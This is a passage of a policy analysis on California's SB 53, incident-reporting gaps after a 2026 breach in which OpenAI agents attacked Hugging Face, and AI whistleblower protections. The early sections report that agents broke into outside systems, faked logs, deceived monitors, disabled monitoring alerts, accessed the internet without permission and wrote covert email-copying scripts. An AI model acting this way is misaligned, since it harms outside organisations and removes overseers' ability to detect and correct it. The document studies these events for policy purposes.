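Jonathan Snow, deputy director of OES's homeland security division, told the Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The investigators published about two weeks later, so he was not responding to the evidence about faked logs. In the remarks Mission Local quoted, he did not say which element was missing.

OES was still defending the law's scope in September. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, and hardly anyone would want OES to receive a report if criminals tricked OpenAI's payroll department into sending them money. But an AI company's models carried out the Hugging Face attack, so the statement does little to settle whether that breach should have been reportable.

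The stated purpose of the reporting rules seems to cover exactly that kind of event. In the findings that open *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that timely reports let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the reporting mechanism as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". A court can use such statements to interpret an ambiguous phrase like "materially increased", but the statements can't override the definition.

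Bauer-Kahan, a senior legislator, told the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53's narrow scope because it builds rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is a fair argument against requiring a licence for every model, but a weaker one for narrow incident reporting, because incident reports are one of the main ways a state learns which risks are no longer hypothetical.

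If the Attorney General sued a developer for failing to report, a court, not OES, would have the final say on what the definition means. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but he alleged unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He also wrote that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Proving that would establish much of what the deception category requires.

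### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. He later claimed that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, citing the bill's multiple "pathways" to trigger it. The bill's wording gives that claim some support.

The final text of SB 1047 would have required a developer to notify the Attorney General within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of several ways. These included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The breach fits both descriptions fairly well, and neither requires deception or an injury.

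Wiener is probably right, but under SB 1047 OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage or something comparably grave. The bill would have removed the dispute about deception but left a version of the dispute about catastrophic risk.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the breach, because the kill switch it required would have helped only if someone had decided to use it. According to Axios, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

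### The other incidents of 2026

The breach was one of many such incidents. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to Reuters reporting cited by Mission Local. In June, one of its agents hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to California's complaint, described in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). OpenAI later disclosed unexpected contact between its agents and websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had broken into outside organisations. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form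 instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site. NPR reports that, according to California, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had made public. SB 53 does not require developers to warn the organisations their models break into, so it did not oblige OpenAI to notify Australia. OpenAI says it has notified those affected.

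A less dramatic disclosure may fit the deception category better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were presumably not in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and disabling monitoring subverts it by any definition. Whether they used deceptive techniques is less clear, since turning monitoring off is different from making it report something false. The catastrophic-risk element would again be in dispute, although a model that its developer can't monitor threatens control more directly than one that steals test answers.

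### Reporting near misses

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft or loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. They would also require reports of events likely to change what officials believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Deception would have to be reported, but an event would no longer have to involve deception to be reportable.

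Axios reports that about a month before the alert of 27 June, an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If SB 53 had covered such events, its 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report this by around the middle of June, about four weeks before the breach. A report on the June alert would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face, or on 29 June under the 48-hour deadline that California's advisers now recommend.

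OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, but someone at the company would have had to write down what had happened and why it was safe to continue, probably with a lawyer reading the draft. Doing so might have led the company to decide differently.

A near miss can also be informative when nothing has gone wrong outside the company. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, Hindustan Times reports. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, which other developers using similar training would want to know.

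This repair would produce more reports, many of them about trivial events. Eighty short reports would be little work for a company with OpenAI's revenue, but OES would have to identify the few that matter. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that how to triage incident information is one of the decisions that will shape California's approach for years, and they expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

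Reporting rules may also discourage candour, because a company that must report every odd thing it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and delay the details of less urgent ones. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments.

Newsom's proposal to add loss-of-control incidents is narrower. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls for a definition "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". In his announcement, reprinted as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), he names the Hugging Face attack as an example. The governor's office evidently did not think the existing definition clearly covered the attack.

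However, "loss of control" could cause the same problem as "deception". According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel describes it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI could argue that its staff never lost control because they could have stopped the agents on 27 June and chose not to. A definition based on what the model did, such as gaining unauthorised access to a system, would be easier to apply.

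### Learning more about unreleased models

California's duty to report incidents covers frontier models that the developer has not released, so the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was not exempt for being unreleased. However, officials lack regular, detailed information about such models when no reportable incident has occurred. Arnold and Llerena argue that this gap will grow because developers will often use their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards. The existing summaries of risks from internal use could fill much of this gap if the law set minimum standards for the assessments behind them.

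Even if the breach had been reportable, the report would have given the state little information, because SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know: how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the developer had removed the models' usual safeguards, and what instructions and incentives the models had. They also list how long the breach went undetected, whether similar things had happened before, and how soon the company warned those affected.

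A company can't answer all of this within 72 hours while it is still trying to contain the incident. The obvious solution, which Arnold and Llerena propose, is a brief notice first and a full report later. They would also give agencies investigative powers, since officials often won't know what to ask until they see the first answers.

The voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face breach produced valuable findings, but OpenAI set limits on what could be investigated, which shows why such powers matter. Mission Local reports that METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

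*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that notifying an authority does not guarantee an independent investigation. OpenAI notified officials in the European Union, whose rules do not require such an investigation. Under the November recommendations in California, licensed evaluators would assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. However, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports. To make auditors more independent, the state's advisers suggest that officials might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

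Rulemaking power would let an agency add unforeseen kinds of incidents to the list of reportable events, or drop ones that had become routine, without waiting for a new statute. But companies would be less certain about their duties, and an agency might keep asking for more, which is presumably why Arnold and Llerena want the power to be narrow.

### OpenAI's own amendments

In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct such as breaking into other organisations' systems and accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, with particular attention to models' attempts to get round internal controls, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia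 de modelos avanzados*.

These duties would address failures in the Hugging Face case, and better monitoring would also help reporting, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But the published accounts don't mention any change to the definition of a critical safety incident. Under its own proposal, OpenAI might have had to monitor its agents more closely without having to report what it saw to OES.

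OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research" and use a meaningful amount of computing power, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could become a "moat" protecting large developers from smaller ones, but allowed that the measures might be necessary anyway. His objection would be weaker if the new duties applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

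The proposal may be a reversal for OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company also lobbied against SB 53. Diario TI is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not name SB 53.

### What has changed by December 2026

California has adopted none of these fixes, Wiblin confirmed in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* shortly before legislators were due back in December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on them, and the speaker of the Assembly calls AI safety a top priority, so a bill in 2027 seems likely.

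The White House's new AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. It then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents during training and responding to them. None of these measures is a statute like SB 53. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

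The New York and Illinois reporting duties that begin in January won't cover a breach like this one either, because both laws define a critical safety incident the same way California's does.

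## Why did staff at AI companies seek legal protection of their own?

About six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. California's reporting rules probably didn't require the company to tell anyone. An employee could have told officials anyway, but it is unclear whether any law would have barred OpenAI from firing them for it. Staff at AI companies had been complaining about this kind of uncertainty since 2024.

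### What ordinary whistleblower law leaves out

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Congress has passed separate ones for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, and the states have added their own. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that most state laws protect only reports that somebody has broken the law, and that federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. (All three writers campaign for stronger protection, and Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders.)

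Protecting people who report violations of the law works reasonably well in an old industry, where regulators have had decades to make dangerous practices illegal. An aircraft mechanic who reports a skipped inspection is reporting a violation, but a researcher who reports that an unreleased model gives good advice on nerve agents probably isn't, since no law prohibits a company from training such a model.

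The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it covers only government employees. A few states, including New York, apply a similar test to private companies. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees at AI companies who report certain dangers.

Securities law offers stronger protection to people who report securities violations, such as lying to investors. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and both include this protection. To use them, an AI researcher worried that a model is dangerous would have to report that the company misled investors about the danger. If the company has told investors candidly that its technology might be dangerous, there may be no violation to report.

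Contracts discourage many of the remaining reports. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to share non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and reveals no secrets. Whistleblower statutes can override such agreements, but employees may not know that.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for past work.

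Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused to sign. He was risking nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". Vox then reported that his signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

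The threat could deter employees from speaking even though OpenAI never carried it out. An employee deciding whether to speak has to guess what the company might do, and even a small chance of losing most of their savings is a strong reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI backed down within about a week of the first report. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Press coverage achieved this without action by a court or regulator, so staff at a less famous company couldn't count on the same result.

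### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

The letter argued that companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments about it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

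1. no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism by interfering with vested pay;
2. a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets;
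4. no retaliation against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request goes furthest, because it would let employees publish information that the company had a contractual right to keep secret. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. But the letter does not say who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed. A company and a frustrated employee would probably disagree about both.

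The letter asked companies to adopt the four principles voluntarily, so an employee might have had no remedy if a company broke them. Its criticism of existing law has had more lasting influence than its requests, and lawmakers have since tried to address that criticism in legislation.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Also in 2024, whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about OpenAI's agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law since the 1980s, obtained a copy. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the letter alleged that the agreements

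- made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations;
- required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities;
- required staff to keep violations confidential;
- made staff give up any reward the government might pay them for reporting.

Staff had to base the complaint on existing law. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report to the commission, so the whistleblowers could object to the contracts without showing that any AI system was dangerous. Winning would have protected their access to the SEC, but it would not have given the commission any authority over a model that might help someone make a weapon.

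OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because exit agreements are private, though former employees are now freer to contradict it.

### Conditions in 2025 and 2026

Meta and OpenAI both have public channels for reporting concerns, according to AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. Employees would learn more from a published policy, such as who reads a report, how soon they will hear back, and whether the people they are complaining about can see it. In July 2026 the initiative was still campaigning for AI companies to publish their policies, so presumably some had not.

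There is little evidence on what employees think. The initiative has run an anonymous online survey of current and former staff at frontier AI companies. It said preliminary results showed that "extremely low percentages" of current insiders trusted the government to handle a report quickly and knowledgeably. One respondent said they didn't know their company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. But the article gives no percentages or sample size, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a voluntary survey about whistleblowing. The results can therefore show that some insiders distrust the official channels, but not how many.

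A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not know either and may keep their own objections to themselves.

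AI company employees also have more to lose than workers in most industries. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Many AI workers depend on their employer for a US visa. Losing their job can mean leaving the country, and a retaliation claim is difficult to pursue from abroad.

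The best-known warnings since 2024 were made directly to the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on X. One was that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported. Within days, his thread helped put pressure on lawmakers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

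Neither Coxon's thread nor the 2024 letter went through the channels that whistleblower laws usually protect. This isn't surprising, because both were mainly about where the whole industry was heading, and a regulator can't do much with such a general warning. Officials could investigate a report that a particular company ignored a particular test result. Employees may also be making such reports in private. Unlike public departures, these reports are confidential, so news coverage doesn't show how many people use the legal channels.

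### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025, Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate to close the gap. By 2026 it had seven Senate sponsors, three Republicans and four Democrats, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to start-ups as well as frontier developers. It defines artificial intelligence broadly but excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

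The bill would protect reports of three things:

- a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

An employee would not have to be right, as long as they reasonably believed that what they reported fell into one of these groups.

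The third group matters most because it doesn't depend on anyone having broken a law. It protects employees who report a *failure to respond* to such a danger, which is slightly narrower than Sayidali and colleagues' description of it as protecting employees who disclose the danger itself. Someone who found an alarming test result and called a regulator the next day, before managers had done anything about it, might not qualify. The second group covers only federal law, so an employee who reported that a developer had hidden an incident from California's OES would need to rely on state law or show that a substantial danger was also involved.

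The bill would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, and to a supervisor or anyone else at the company with authority to deal with the problem. It would not protect statements to journalists or the public. No contract could waive its protections, so OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have taken away Kokotajlo's right to go to Congress. But he wanted to be free to criticise the company in public, which the bill would not have protected.

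Ganz and Koch say that protecting public disclosure would be unprecedented in American law, and they don't recommend it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative had earlier faulted California's expert group for failing to propose such protection. The newer position may well be right about what legislators will accept, but it leaves out the part of the 2024 letter that mattered most when every other channel had failed.

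### How a complaint would work

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill would also bar companies from forcing the dispute into arbitration.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim. In the bill, however, that limit applies only to lawsuits, and employees must complain to the Department of Labor before they can sue. Those complaints would follow the procedures in an existing law for aviation workers, which allows only 90 days to file. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss that deadline and lose the chance to sue.

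The burden of proof also comes from the aviation law. The employee must show that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI in January, the company, which holds the emails and personnel files, would therefore have to prove much of the case. The executive would still have to show that her objections counted as protected reports and contributed to her dismissal.

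Employees who won their cases would get their jobs back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill doesn't mention equity. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let employees recover it but want the law to say so. Based on their pay figures, an engineer on the median package who was out of work for a year would get about $1.1 million in doubled pay if equity were included and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it weren't.

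Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no cash rewards for reporting. It also doesn't deal with visas. Ganz and Koch propose letting a foreign worker who is fired for reporting stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe the conduct they reported took place.

### What worries employers

A company's most valuable trade secrets may be in the same documents as its safety problems. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Sharing the second kind would not help anyone copy the system. The distinction is useful, but a test result often makes little sense without some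 account of how the company built the model.

The bill limits the damage by protecting only reports made to officials or people inside the company. But it might not stop a company from suing an employee over trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets employees confidentially give the government a trade secret to report a suspected violation of law, but this may not cover a danger that breaks no law. A court might treat a trade-secret lawsuit as retaliation. To remove the doubt, Ganz and Koch propose giving employees immunity for protected reports.

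Security is a more serious worry, because a precise report on how someone could steal a model's weights would also help a thief. The bill would protect an employee who sent such a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and it sets no rules for how they must store it. Ganz and Koch want the bodies that receive reports to have secure systems and staff who understand AI. Those requirements would answer much of the objection, but the bill doesn't include them. Keeping employees quiet doesn't fix the weakness, though, and employees have less reason to report it outside the company if the company fixes it promptly.

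Employers may also fear mistaken reports. Someone on one team can see an alarming result without knowing that another team has already dealt with it. The reasonable-belief test is meant to screen out careless accusations. Ganz and Koch's version is based on what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in the same position, so an experienced safety researcher would have to meet a higher standard than a new recruit in sales. Some reasonable reports will still be wrong, but a mistaken report does much less harm when it is made confidentially to an official who can ask follow-up questions than when it is posted on X. Employers therefore have a reason to want a legal channel that works.

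Safety researchers are a harder case because finding problems is their job. If every worrying memo counts as a protected report, a company may hesitate to dismiss anyone on its safety team, even for poor work. But excluding routine memos would give the least protection to the people most likely to notice a danger. Ganz and Koch would protect these researchers explicitly. The bill appears to cover reports to a supervisor whether or not they are part of the job, and a company could still dismiss a researcher for poor work if it had good records of it.

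California's expert group noted that covering contractors might require companies to pay for additional reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative replied that most of these companies already have to offer such channels in Europe. Opening an existing channel to contractors would be a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. Grassley's office said twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. BillTrack50 still listed the referral as the bill's latest action a year later.

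Grassley has tried twice to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains that a single objection blocks such a request. The standalone bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500, and there is no sign that Congress has enacted it since.

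Another possible route through the House was the large AI package that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June, which contained its own whistleblower protections. Obernolte said in September that its pieces could be recombined for a vote in December, Saxena reported. But Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought passing an AI bill would probably be impossible even in the weeks after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

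President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, and in a February letter his administration called a Utah bill "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but would also have required safety plans and incident reports. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how the White House views whistleblower protection alone. Grassley's bill places no limits on what companies may build, which should make it easier for a Republican president to accept. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

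## Who is protected, for reporting what, and to whom?

Until Congress passes something like Grassley's bill, state law provides most of the protection for staff at AI companies. California's matters most because so many of the companies are based there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 added section 1107.1, which also protects reports of some dangers that break no law, but only when a "covered employee" makes them.

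### Reporting a violation

Under section 1102.5, an employer may not punish an employee for reporting a violation to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The section also protects testimony before a public body conducting an investigation or hearing. Employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that the information showed a violation.

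SB 53 made this older law much more useful to AI staff because it gave AI companies new duties, and staff can report violations of them. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, any employee can now report that a developer has hidden a critical safety incident, released a frontier model without a transparency report, or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Any employee of a large developer can also report that it has broken its own safety framework.

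How much this helps ordinary staff depends partly on what their company has promised. If a large developer's framework promises not to release a model that gives expert help with nerve agents, releasing one is a violation that anyone at the company may report. If the framework makes no such promise, the release may be lawful, and section 1102.5 won't protect an employee who reports it. Staff can therefore safely report less when the framework is vague.

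An employee who tells OES about an incident on day 3 of the developer's 15-day reporting period isn't yet reporting a violation. Once the deadline has passed, an employee who reasonably believes that the company has told nobody can report both the incident and the company's failure to report it. The Institute notes that this gives a company a reason to tell its staff when it has filed a report.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

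California's expert group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports of legal as well as illegal acts. Its example was a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy, which could be dangerous but legal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, quotes this passage as a reason for the new protections.

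Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who report a frontier developer's activities if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also protects them when they report violations of SB 53, a protection that overlaps with the general whistleblower law.

The danger has to be a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI says a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and worries that people will stay quiet because harm is hard to estimate. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

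The threshold is a bigger problem for moderate dangers than for the worst ones. An employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, so someone who finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen doesn't have to predict the number of victims. But an employee who thinks a model might disable the equipment in one hospital can't easily tell whether the law would protect a report.

SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone has been hurt. San Francisco Public Press lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, which seems to be a misreading. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but this part of the law uses the list of incidents to determine which employees are covered, not to limit what they may report. The law does not separately protect warnings that a smaller incident is likely, so an employee who fears that poor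 security will lead to a theft and a few injuries may have no protection.

Section 1107.1 is broader than the incident-reporting rules in that its definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model. A covered employee at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

However, the definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, compares such activity to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people's health. An employee who feared a catastrophe from a lawful military use of a model would have to look elsewhere for protection.

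### Who counts as a covered employee?

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute does not specify whether this depends on a person's job description or the work they actually do.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase could cover a large share of a company's staff. For whistleblowing purposes, a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident even if it causes only a loss of property, so anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for addressing that risk. On a narrow reading, the phrase might cover only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but says a court may have to decide.

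In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, whether an OpenAI employee was protected could have depended on their job. The staff who were on call when a security tool flagged suspicious agents on 27 June were probably covered, since responding to such alerts was their job. A researcher on another project who saw the same agents reaching the internet might not have been covered, and would have risked reporting the danger to the Attorney General without protection unless they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken the law.

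One argument for limiting the protection to people who work on safety is that they are likely to make better-informed reports, which the Institute accepts. But people outside the safety team also notice problems, and they have to decide whether to report them before any court has ruled on whether they count as safety staff.

### How contractors lost their protection

SB 53 began as a whistleblower bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as protecting whistleblowers who reported "critical risks" and setting up a group to plan a public computing cluster. San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill, removed the contractors, board members and officers.

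The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It warns that this would leave outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, unprotected.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had raised concerns about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information, and that the more people the law protected, the more might use it unfairly. Wiener told the paper he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office would not name the people involved. The purpose of the change is therefore fairly clear, but it is unclear who asked for it.

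The trade-secret argument is weak for outside testers, because they already have access to sensitive information and SB 53 protects only reports to officials and people inside the company. The argument is stronger for the industry's other contractors, who often outnumber employees, but lawmakers could have limited the protections to contractors who work on safety. HB 3506, a separate Illinois bill, would have done roughly that by protecting contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers involved in assessing or managing the risk of critical harm.

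Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the whole whistleblower section. In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, they argued that the section rewrote the law for a single industry and that people could disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". But California already has a separate whistleblower law for health care, which covers unsafe conditions that may not be illegal. Researchers do disagree about risk, but the reasonable-cause test allows for this, because two people can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same result.

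The exclusion matters because AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, evaluation firms get no protection for helping a government investigation either. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years could argue in court that they are legally an employee, but relying on that argument would be very risky.

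Ganz and Koch, in their guide to AI whistleblower law, recommend covering outside evaluators and their staff, board members, former employees and job applicants. They also recommend protecting close relatives and co-workers whom a company might punish to deter a whistleblower. The Institute makes a similar point about spouses, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

### Whom an employee may tell

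Section 1107.1 protects reports to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 protects reports to journalists or the public, even when the danger is urgent.

"The Attorney General" almost certainly means California's rather than the federal one, though Luskin says this is unclear. SB 53 elsewhere requires California's Attorney General to summarise these reports, and the US Attorney General would presumably count as a federal authority anyway. Luskin and the Institute also both ask whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. That uncertainty is more serious, and an employee has no safe way to find out.

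The list also omits OES, the office that receives companies' incident reports. Section 1102.5 still protects an employee who reports a violation to OES, because it covers reports to any government agency. But neither section protects a covered employee who tells OES about a grave danger that breaks no law. The omission may be an oversight. In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 lets both the Attorney General and OES pass on reports from covered employees, so its drafters seem to have expected OES to receive such reports.

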